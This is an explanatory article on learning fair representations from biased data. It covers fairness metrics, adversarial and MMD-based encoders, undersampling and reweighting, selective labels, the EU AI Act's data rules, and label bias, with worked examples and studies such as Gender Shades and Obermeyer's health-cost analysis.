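# Learning Fair Representations from Biased Data: Historical Discrimination, Undersampling and Distribution Shift

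## What a fair representation is and which data it is judged on

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that recodes data about people so that models trained on the recoded data do not treat some groups unfairly. A function called the encoder, now usually a neural network, turns a person's recorded details into a list of numbers called a representation. A second function, the classifier, makes the prediction from the representation instead of the original record. Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, write this as $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the original record, $g$ the encoder and $f$ the classifier. The encoder should keep whatever helps with the prediction and drop whatever reveals the sensitive attribute, which is the group membership at issue, such as sex or race.

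Suppose a firm wants to screen job applicants with a model trained on its personnel files, which rate 50% of past employees in group A and 30% of those in group B as good performers. A model trained only to minimise average error on these files will tend to reproduce that difference in its predictions. Deleting the group membership column does not generally prevent this, because other columns carry some of the same information. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) gives the example of ZIP code, which correlates with ethnicity in the United States and elsewhere. A fair encoder therefore also has to remove the information about group membership in these other columns.

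### The promise of 2013

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, gave the idea the form it still has. They imagined two parties. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, sees the sensitive attribute and builds the encoder. Vendors, who want accurate predictions for their own purposes, receive only the representations. Such an encoder, they wrote, could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Somebody cleans the data once, and nobody has to police what the vendors do afterwards. (Later theory showed that no encoder can keep this promise for every population, except a useless one that gives everybody the same representation.)

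Their own encoder places a set of reference points, called prototypes, among the people in the data. It describes each person by a list of probabilities, one per prototype, with higher values for nearer prototypes. Training moves the prototypes so as to keep down a weighted sum of three penalties:

- the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, added up over the prototypes
- the error in reconstructing the original record from the representation
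- the error in predicting the label

If the first penalty reaches zero, a classifier that uses a fixed weighted sum of the probabilities must give both groups the same average prediction. As Zemel and colleagues acknowledge, the argument depends on that weighted sum. Two groups can have the same average on every prototype while one group's values are clustered and the other's are scattered, and a vendor who receives the probabilities themselves could detect the difference with a nonlinear classifier. Zemel and colleagues aimed to cover "any classification algorithm" but had not yet proved the result for such a vendor.

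Even so, the early evidence was encouraging. One experiment used Adult, a census dataset of 45,222 people. The encoder was trained to support income predictions, with gender as the sensitive attribute. A new linear classifier was then fitted to the same representations to predict age, a task the encoder had not been trained for. Compared with a linear model on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap in positive predictions between women and men fell by more than 97%. The training and test data both came from Adult.

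### What counts as fair

That gap is only one way to measure unfairness. Suppose the firm tries a model on 100 past employees from each group, with these (invented) results:

| Rating in the files | Model's prediction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 40 | 24 |
| Good | Not good | 10 | 6 |
| Not good | Good | 10 | 14 |
| Not good | Not good | 40 | 56 |

*Demographic parity* requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The model predicts "good" for 50 people in A and 38 in B, so it fails by 12 percentage points.

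*Equalized odds* requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. Among people with good ratings, the model predicts "good" for 40 of 50 in A and 24 of 30 in B, which is 80% in both. Among the others, it predicts "good" for 10 of 50 in A and 14 of 70 in B, which is 20% in both. The model therefore satisfies equalized odds, and also *equal opportunity*, which requires only equal true positive rates.

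*Calibration by group* requires that a given score correspond to the same actual risk in every group, or in this example the same actual chance of a good rating. The model fails this requirement because, of the people for whom it predicts "good", 80% have good ratings in A (40 of 50) and only 63% in B (24 of 38).

The failure follows from the difference in prevalence, the share of each group whose label is positive. Group B has fewer good performers and more people who are not, so equal error rates produce fewer correct "good" predictions and more wrong ones. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, report the general result that, outside trivial cases, no model can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of positive predictions at the same time. One trivial case is a perfect predictor, which would match the files exactly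 and satisfy both equalized odds and calibration. It would still predict "good" for 50% of A and 30% of B, so enforcing demographic parity on these files necessarily reduces accuracy.

Demographic parity is also the only one of these measures that doesn't use the ratings. The others are calculated as if every rating were correct. If managers underrated people in group B, a model could satisfy equalized odds on the files while repeating the managers' mistakes.

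### Training the encoder

Many methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Cerrato and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{class}}(\theta) + \gamma\,L_{\text{fair}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the encoder and the classifier, $L_{\text{class}}$ for the prediction error on the training labels, and $L_{\text{fair}}$ for a penalty on group information in the representation. The weight $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the method is ordinary training, and at 1 the encoder can return the same numbers for everybody, which hides the group perfectly but gives the classifier no information to predict from. Some methods, like the 2013 one, add a third term for reconstruction error so that the representation stays useful for tasks not yet specified.

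There are two common ways to compute the penalty. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) uses a second network, the adversary, to predict the group from the representation. Training alternates between adjusting the adversary to predict the group better and, with the adversary held fixed, adjusting the encoder to make those predictions worse while keeping the label predictions good. The paper offers no guarantee that training converges. The adversary's strength also has to be balanced, because a very strong adversary gives the encoder only a faint signal about how to change, and a weak one gives it an uninformative signal.

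A strong adversary is useful because its score can limit the demographic parity gap that any vendor's classifier produces. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. An adversary's score is the share of group A it identifies correctly, plus the share of group B it identifies correctly, minus 1, so blind guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. Suppose the classifier in the table runs on representations. Each "good" can then be read as a guess that the person belongs to A, and every other prediction as a guess of B. These guesses are right for 50% of A and 62% of B, so the score is 0.12, which is exactly the classifier's demographic parity gap. The same conversion works for every classifier, so the best possible adversary scores at least as high as the largest gap any classifier can produce. If that adversary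 scores 0.05, no vendor, careless or malicious, can produce a gap of more than 5 percentage points in that population.

When even the best adversary scores 0, the representation has the same distribution in every group. This property is called *marginal invariance*, and every classifier built on such a representation satisfies demographic parity. If the adversary also receives each person's true label, the goal of training is instead *class-conditional invariance*, which means that the representation has the same distribution in every group among people with the same label. Predictions of that label from such a representation satisfy equalized odds.

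The theorem gives no guarantee for labels other than the one used to train the adversary, but the representation can still reduce unfairness when predicting them. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on health insurance records with one measure of illness as the label, froze it, and fitted classifiers for ten other medical conditions. The equalized odds gap was on average about 20% smaller than for models trained directly on the raw data.

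The alternative to an adversary is to measure the distance between the groups' distributions directly. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, use a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$L_{\text{fair}} = \left\| \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i \in A}\psi(z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{j \in B}\psi(z_j) \right\|^2$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is the representation of person $i$, $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the group sizes, and $\psi$ is a fixed transformation that expands each representation into many features. If $\psi$ left $z$ unchanged, the penalty would compare only averages and, like the prototype method, miss differences in spread. With a rich enough $\psi$ and enough data, the penalty is zero only when the two groups' representations have the same distribution.

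A low penalty in training does not prove that the group information is gone. Cerrato and colleagues trained eight methods on six datasets, then searched automatically for the model that best recovered the group from the finished representations. Where the encoder was deterministic and returned finely graded numbers, the models found this way predicted the group better than chance at many or all settings of $\gamma$, in some cases even though the method's own decisions looked fair. Encoders that add randomness, or that round their output to a few values, hid the group much better at high $\gamma$. This is partly because an encoder that gives every distinct record a distinct output loses no information, however close together the outputs lie, so a more powerful model may still separate them.

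Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, respond with a statistical test. The user sets a confidence level and a limit on the demographic parity gap. The method trains an encoder and a separate adversary on most of the data, measures the gap in the adversary's predictions on held-out data, and releases the encoder only if a confidence bound on that gap is within the limit. In experiments on three datasets at 90% confidence, the limit held in at least 90% of runs. Several older methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data from the same source.

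The guarantee assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible one and that future people come from the same distribution as the training data. A change in the labels alone would not weaken the guarantee, because demographic parity ignores labels, but Luo and colleagues leave changes in the inputs or in the groups' proportions to future work.

### Which population the test should use

Every gap quoted so far is measured on a particular set of people, and the firm could choose among three. The first is the past employees in the training data, as the files describe them. The second is the population on which the firm, or another firm, will use the model. The third is the *fair world*, the hypothetical population without the discrimination in question that unbiased data would describe.

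Researchers easily shift between these standards. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes three approaches. Some researchers test on fresh data from the training distribution, which in effect ignores bias in the dataset. Others assume that the training data contain a known misleading correlation and test on data without it. Others ignore accuracy and require only equal rates across groups. These standards are often incompatible, so a method can meet one and fail another even when no one has made an error. Jones and Glocker use the fair-world standard, under which the fairest model is the one that predicts best on a possibly hypothetical dataset with every unfair influence removed.

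How accurate the firm's model is depends on which data it is judged on. A model that says "good" for exactly the people with good ratings makes no errors on the files. If half of group B would earn good ratings in the fair world, the same model misjudges at least 20 of every 100 people in that group. If the fair world has the same rates as the files, 50% and 30%, the model misjudges nobody, and making the rates equal introduces errors. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues listed as an open problem the case where the outcome really does correlate with group membership. Chouldechova and Roth add that correcting the data generally requires either knowing how the measurement went wrong or judging what unbiased data would look like.

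The population on which a firm uses the model raises a separate problem, *distribution shift*: it differs statistically from the training data. Most fairness methods assume that it does not, according to *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey of the exceptions. The main kinds take their names from what changes:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change and their link to the labels does not, as when another firm attracts more experienced applicants.
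- Label shift: prevalence changes, while people with the same label and group look as they did before.
- Demographic shift: the groups' proportions change, as when group B is half of one workforce and a tenth of another.
- Concept shift: the link from inputs to labels changes, so that a CV that goes with a good rating at one firm goes with a poor one elsewhere.

The definition of label shift here follows *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022). The 2024 survey also lists dependence shift, a change in the relationship between labels and groups. For instance, a label's rates in two groups might be 50% and 30% at one firm but 40% in both groups at another. A firm can also face a shift without moving its model. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) points out that introducing a predictor into a decision process can itself cause concept shift, even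 if the same kinds of people keep applying.

A model can become more or less fair this way even if its error rates never change. With the 80% and 20% rates from the table and group A unchanged, the model labels 50% of group B "good" at a firm where half of B performs well, and the demographic parity gap disappears. At a firm where only a tenth of B performs well, it labels 26% of B "good", and the gap doubles to 24 points.

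The firm's files therefore don't show what the records would look like without bias. The figures could be 50% in both groups, some other pair, or the same 50% and 30%. And if the firm trains a representation that is fair on its own records, the files don't show whether it would stay fair at another firm.

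## How undersampling a group distorts what a model learns

Suppose the firm's files cover 950 past employees from group A and only 50 from group B, although its applicants divide evenly between the groups. This is *under-representation*, which means that a group, or its members with a certain label, appears less often in the data than in the population. It makes estimates for group B noisy, and an encoder with limited capacity may keep the features that matter for group A and drop those that matter for group B. If people are missing because of their outcomes, or the outcomes they would have had, even a very large dataset gives a wrong picture of the group.

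### Noisy estimates

If 30% of all the people in group B would be good performers, a random sample of 50 will often contain more or fewer than 15. The standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, measures the typical gap between the sample share and the true share, where $p$ is the true share and $n$ is the sample size. It is 6.5 percentage points for the 50 people in B and 1.6 points for the 950 in A, whose true share is 50%. If the dataset were a hundred times larger, B would have 5,000 people and a standard error of 0.65 points.

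Noise also affects measurements of fairness. The true positive rate in group B is estimated from only about 15 people with good ratings. If the model's true rate is 80%, the standard error is about 10 points, so the firm could easily measure 70% or 90%. The same noise affects the training of a fair encoder, because a penalty such as maximum mean discrepancy compares the groups' averages, and an average over 50 people varies considerably from sample to sample.

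Sometimes a developer creates the shortage on purpose. The Australian Human Rights Commission illustrates this with an imaginary lender whose records from 2015 to 2020 reflect a bias against women that fades over time. Training only on recent records reduces wrongful rejections of women. But if the lender keeps only the records from 2019 to 2020, too little data remains, and the model makes new errors on both women and men.

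### Limited room in the encoder

Suppose the encoder can keep only one feature, and both groups start with a 30% error rate. Years of experience would cut the rate to 10% in group A only, and professional certificates would cut it to 10% in group B only. Keeping experience leaves 95 errors in A and 15 in B, 110 in all. Keeping certificates leaves 285 in A and 5 in B, 290 in all. Ordinary training minimises total errors, so it keeps experience, and group B's error rate stays at 30%.

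A hundred times as many files in the same proportions would not change that choice, since both totals would grow a hundredfold. But the extra files would justify a larger encoder. Using certificates as well as experience removes 10 errors from the original 1,000 files, a gain that could come from a chance pattern among 50 people. In 100,000 files it removes 1,000 errors, which chance could not plausibly produce. With both features, the error rate is 10% in each group. More data therefore reduces this harm only if the firm also uses a larger encoder, and the harm never arises where the same features work for both groups.

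### Reweighting the groups

The usual correction leaves the data alone and changes how much each group counts in training:

$$\hat R_\lambda(f) = (1-\lambda)\,\hat R_A(f) + \lambda\,\hat R_B(f)$$

Here $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ are the model's average errors on the training records of each group, and $\lambda$ is the weight on group B. Setting $\lambda$ to B's share of the training data gives ordinary training. Setting it to B's share of the target population, the one on which the firm will use the model, gives *importance weighting*. Each person in group $g$ then counts

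$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ in the target population}}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the training data}}$$

times. If B makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, each person in B counts five times and each person in A about 0.56 times.

With unlimited data this is the right correction. With a limited sample it is usually not the best one, as Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show. They bound the expected excess error on the target population, meaning the error beyond that of the best available model, by a sum of two terms:

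$$C_{\text{bias}}\,(\lambda-\pi_{\text{target}})^2 + C_{\text{var}}\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{n_B}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_A}\right)$$

The $\pi_{\text{target}}$ in the first term is B's share of the target population, so that term penalises training for the wrong mixture. The second term measures noise, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of training records. With 2,000 records, 200 of them from B, the expression in brackets equals 1/2,000 under ordinary training ($\lambda = 0.1$) and 1/720 under full importance weighting ($\lambda = 0.5$). By this measure, full reweighting reduces precision as much as discarding almost two thirds of the records.

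The weight that minimises the bound lies between the two:

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{target}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{train}}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{b}{C_{\text{bias}}+b}, \qquad b = C_{\text{var}}\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

As the number of examples from each group grows, $b$ and $\gamma$ approach zero and full weighting becomes best. If the same predictor is best for both groups, $C_{\text{bias}}$ is zero, $\gamma$ is 1, and ordinary training is best no matter how imbalanced the data is.

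Asiaee and Aryan tested this on 2,000 artificial records with the proportions above and a different labelling rule for each group. The best weight was about 0.30, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$. (With the same constants and a hundred times as many records, the formula would give about 0.496.) The log loss, a measure of prediction error, averaged 0.542 at that weight, 0.551 under ordinary training and 0.556 under full weighting. Results varied by about 0.04 from run to run, so the advantage is small. The evidence against full weighting is clearer when the undersampled group has very few people. Asiaee and Aryan also trained models on 500 records from the Adult census data, about five of them for women, and tested them on a population that was half women. Full weighting reached 81.3% accuracy and varied widely between runs, while ordinary training reached 82.1% and the intermediate weight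 82.3%.

Training on the wrong mixture of groups can also make a fairness rule look better than it is. With 1,000 Adult records, 5% of them from women, a model with a demographic parity penalty reached 76.2% accuracy on a half-female population. Ordinary training reached 74.8%, so the penalty seemed to improve accuracy. But a model with the intermediate weight reached 77.5%, 1.3 points higher than the model with the penalty. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that the penalty had partly corrected the proportions by accident. Their logic is sound, but the size of the effect is doubtful, because ordinary training scored 82.3% in their harsher test, which used the same number of records with only 1% from women.

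### Gender Shades and the audits after it

The best-known example of a neglected group comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard test collections, so a program could do well on them while often failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a balanced test set. They measured the make-up of test collections, not of the companies' training data, so their figures alone don't establish how much of the gap came from undersampling.

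When auditors repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft achieved its improvement by balancing its datasets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review of the related task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

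Accuracy on that task has risen sharply, but large relative gaps remain. In US government tests from March 2025, the ten best systems wrongly matched two different people about 23 times as often for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as often for women as for men. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the US standards institute's page for these tests, lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause. The Federation of American Scientists describes a possible mechanism, in which a network trained on few faces from a group may not learn the features that distinguish its members. In support, its review cites the finding that Western systems do better on white faces and East Asian systems do better on East Asian faces.

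However, balancing the data doesn't always close the accuracy gap between groups. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) compared bearded and clean-shaven faces. Larger training sets raised accuracy for every hairstyle, but the differences between hairstyles persisted, even with a balanced training set. Images can also differ systematically between groups that are equally represented. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in one dataset with equal numbers of images from four ethnic groups, Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger than the others.

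Test collections still underrepresent darker skin, as Buolamwini and Gebru found. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to estimate skin tones on a ten-step scale in popular face datasets. None of the datasets, including two meant for fairness testing, had a substantial share of faces in the five darkest tones.

### Removing a group on purpose

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used experiments to isolate the effect of a group's absence from the training data, which audits of finished products cannot do. They took five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and left the test data intact. They used ordinary training and ran each experiment ten times. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in the advantaged group's favour, in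 percentage points. The tabular results are for logistic regression.

| Dataset and group removed | None removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| Compas (reoffending), African-Americans | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Crime (violent crime rate), non-white communities | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 |
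| German (credit risk), people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Only the chest X-rays and Adult with women removed showed a statistically significant increase, and in Adult it appeared only when all the women had been removed. Other models and fairness measures gave broadly similar results. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise under-representation in training data, and they found that wrong labels did much more damage.

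The theory of reweighting offers a plausible explanation. When one predictor suits both groups, a model trained on one of them also works for the other. A group can also still be large after 80% of it is removed. In Adult, more than 2,000 women remain, which is plenty for a logistic regression. Face recognition may differ because the features that distinguish people within one group are less useful within another. Some of the rows that show little change are also weak evidence that undersampling has no effect. In the German credit data, the gap varied by 13 points between runs on the complete training set, more than the average gap, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

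Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as a blanket excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise saving scarce, high-quality data on a disadvantaged group for testing, where a small sample makes the measured gap unreliable. Their experiments also don't show what happens when people are missing because of their outcomes. The researchers removed members of a group at random and tested each model on a random sample of the original dataset, so anyone missing from that dataset was also missing from the test data.

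### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether a person repays only if it grants the loan. Data of this kind have *selective labels*: the decision determines whose outcome enters the records. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 600 in each would repay (invented figures):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repaid | 480 | 180 |
| Accepted, defaulted | 120 | 20 |
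| Rejected, would have repaid | 120 | 420 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 280 | 380 |

The lender sees only the first two rows. In them, 80% of group A and 90% of group B repay, although the true figure is 60% in both. The standard error of B's 90% is 2.1 points. With a hundred times as many applicants it falls to 0.21 points, and the estimate is still 30 points too high. Importance weighting by group doesn't help either, because it assumes that only the groups' proportions are wrong. Counting the 200 accepted people in B five times over leaves their repayment rate at 90%. (Where positive examples are missing in certain known ways, an equal opportunity rule can recover the best classifier, as Asiaee and Aryan note.)

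The fairness test fails as well. Of the people who would repay, the lender accepts 80% in group A and 30% in group B, an equal opportunity gap of 50 points. But everybody in the records was accepted, so the acceptance rate in the records is 100% for both groups and the gap is zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity gap is always zero when measured only on accepted people. For two other measures, the gap among accepted people can be nonzero, but a gap of zero still doesn't imply fairness in the whole population.

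One remedy is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes. For the difference between the groups' repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_B\,\epsilon_B - r_A\,\epsilon_A)$$

where $r$ is a group's rejection rate and $\epsilon$ the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among its rejected members. If the model overestimates by 10 points in both groups, the example gives $0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 4$ points. The lender would measure a gap of 4 points where none exists, even though the model is equally wrong about both groups.

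Nobody can check $\epsilon$ directly, because rejected people have no recorded outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people the lender accepted earlier, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects. This works only if everyone who might be rejected also had some chance of being accepted. The lender must therefore sometimes lend to applicants it is unsure about, and the method rewards it for doing so.

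They tested the method in a simulation in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Four existing methods, which either ignored fairness or measured it only on accepted people, produced true equal opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 points. The new method produced a gap of 3 points, and a comparison method with access to every true outcome produced a gap of 5. But the simulated lender's reward, which started at 1,000, reached only 1,246 under the new method, compared with 1,625 to 1,630 under the four existing methods. A variant that rejected everyone whose chance of acceptance was below 25%, which broke the method's assumption, still kept the gap to 5 points. The results were weaker in a simulated school admissions task, where the new method and the comparison method both left a gap of 12 points in students' chances of passing the exam.

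### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. Training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 10*. The data must also take account of the place and setting of use. The duty does not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation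 Timeline* (2026).

The article refers to the population of intended use but sets no measure or threshold, so "representative" could describe either of two samples. If 5% of a system's users belong to group B, a sample of 1,000 with 50 people from B matches the population but gives noisy estimates for B. Taking 500 people from each group gives much better estimates for B, but the sample no longer matches the population.

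The lender's case is harder. Ceccon and colleagues propose measuring under-representation as the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's, and leave the acceptable limit to the user. Among all applicants in the example, that difference is zero. Among those with known outcomes, 600 from A and 200 from B, it is 50 points. Even if the lender had accepted equal numbers from each group, its data would not show how rejected applicants would have repaid. Article 10 requires providers to identify relevant data gaps and to examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. That fits a lender that trains on its own past decisions. But the Act's preamble, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, presumes that a provider meets the relevant data requirement if it trained and tested the system on data reflecting the setting of use.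 It leaves open whether records of accepted borrowers meet that condition when the system will judge everyone who applies.

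## How past discrimination enters labels and features, and why the data cannot reveal it

The lender's records were misleading because outcomes were missing, but complete records can reflect discrimination too. The firm has a rating for every past employee, and fewer people in group B have good ones. Managers may have underrated them. The firm may have based its ratings on something easier to measure than performance, such as sales, after giving group B the worse territories. Or people in group B may really have performed worse, because the firm gave them less training.

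Underrating and unfair sales figures both produce *label bias*, meaning the recorded labels differ from the truth in a way that depends on the group. But unequal training produces correct labels, because the unfairness happened before anyone recorded them.

### Biased judgements

Label bias is easiest to picture when the label is a person's judgment. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) gives the example of loan data in which annotators estimated applicants' creditworthiness and undervalued certain groups. Medical labels are often judgments too. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes chest X-rays that doctors label by different standards for different groups, for instance because the groups attend different hospitals.

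Features can be wrong in the same way even if every label is right. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that a lender might measure job stability by "days worked in the past three years", which counts against women who took maternity leave. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, note that a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing. They add that so much data has this problem that researchers may have to choose between discarding nearly all of it and keeping biased data.

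### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

US healthcare provides a well-documented case of a convenient but biased label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial program that selects patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was the cost of their care.

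The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year. It automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

The program was close to calibrated by group for costs but far from calibrated for health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

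The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, competing demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by them. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts costs accurately must underestimate the needs of Black patients.

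To measure the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same records, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

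| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ moderately in which outcomes they predict well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The program's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without removing group information from the inputs.

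Arrest records create a similar problem for models that predict crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. A model trained to predict arrests therefore learns patterns in policing as well as in offending.

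### Accurate records of disadvantage

A better label solves the hospital's problem because the old one measured the wrong thing, but it doesn't help when discrimination has changed the outcome itself. Kusner and Loftus describe employers who are less likely to hire a person with a disability, which makes it harder for that person to repay a loan. If the person then defaults, the lender's record of the default is correct, so checking it for errors would not reveal the discrimination.

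Equal opportunity doesn't detect this kind of unfairness because it compares only people who repay. A lender could satisfy this criterion by approving the same share of those people in both groups, even if discrimination elsewhere kept many disabled people from repaying.

Disadvantage can also affect features that a machine records accurately. In another X-ray example from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, doctors diagnose one group later in the course of a disease, so the same condition looks more severe in that group's images, even though both the images and the diagnoses are accurate.

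Accurate records of disadvantage can help or hurt a group, depending on what the prediction is for. In the hospital study, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for White patients. That difference would help Black patients get into a program that offers care to the sickest, but a lower repayment rate would hurt a poorer group when a lender is trying to avoid likely defaulters.

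### Two worlds with the same files

The firm's ratings of 50% and 30% fit at least two very different situations:

- In World 1, the ratings are accurate. Half of group A and 30% of group B perform well.
- In World 2, half of each group performs well, but managers marked down 40% of group B's good performers. That leaves 60% of 50%, which is again 30%.

More detailed records might seem to settle the matter, since the firm also knows each person's qualifications and experience. They don't if managers marked down the same share of good performers whatever their other details. Write $y$ for the recorded rating, $y^*$ for true performance, $x$ for the features and $v$ for the share of group B's good performers whom managers marked down. Then

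$$P(y=1 \mid x, B) = (1-v)\,P(y^*=1 \mid x, B)$$

World 1 has $v = 0$ and World 2 has $v = 0.4$. Fogliato and colleagues use the same equation for arrests and offences, but allow $v$ to vary with $x$. The next table applies the equation to invented figures for 200 people in each group, half of whom hold a professional certificate.

| 100 people in each row | Rated "good" in the files | Good performers in World 1 | Good performers in World 2 |
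|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, certificate | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Group A, no certificate | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Group B, certificate | 45 | 45 | 75 |
| Group B, no certificate | 15 | 15 | 25 |

The firm sees only the first column of figures, which is the same in World 1 and World 2. Every statistical test and every method of training an encoder therefore gives the same result in both worlds, however many files of the same kind the firm collects.

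Yet the two worlds require different representations. In World 2, a certificate means the same thing in both groups, so the encoder can keep the certificate and drop the group. In World 1, a certificate holder has a 75% chance of performing well in group A and a 45% chance in group B, so a representation without the group loses useful information.

Suppose the firm trains one classifier on each representation and predicts "good" whenever a good rating is more likely than not. With the group included, the classifier selects certificate holders in A and nobody in B. Without it, the classifier selects certificate holders in both groups. For the 200 people in group B, the numbers of errors are:

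| Representation | Errors according to the files | True errors in World 1 | True errors in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate and group | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Certificate only | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Judging by the files, including the group is better. This is true in World 1, but in World 2 including the group doubles the errors.

The files do place some limits on $v$. If $v$ is the same for everybody in group B, it cannot exceed 0.55, because a higher value would mean that more than 100% of certificate holders perform well. The true share of good performers in B is then between 30% and 67%. If $v$ can vary with employees' features, that share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. The firm could work out a constant $v$ if it knew that some recognisable kind of employee in group B always performs well, since any poor ratings for those people would have to be mistakes. But it could not learn this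 from the ratings alone.

The problem also arises with data other than ratings. Jones and Glocker argue that, for any training dataset, researchers can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the data equally well, with the same fairness method appropriate under one and inappropriate under the other. In Kusner and Loftus's example of visa decisions, data from a system in which an applicant's religion affects the decision can look identical to data from one in which it doesn't.

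In World 1, the 30% could result from the firm's refusal to train people in group B, or from something that nobody considers unfair. Perfect ratings would distinguish World 1 from World 2, but not one of these causes from the other. Whether a model should aim to predict the performance that unequal training produced is also partly a value judgement.

### Evidence from outside the files

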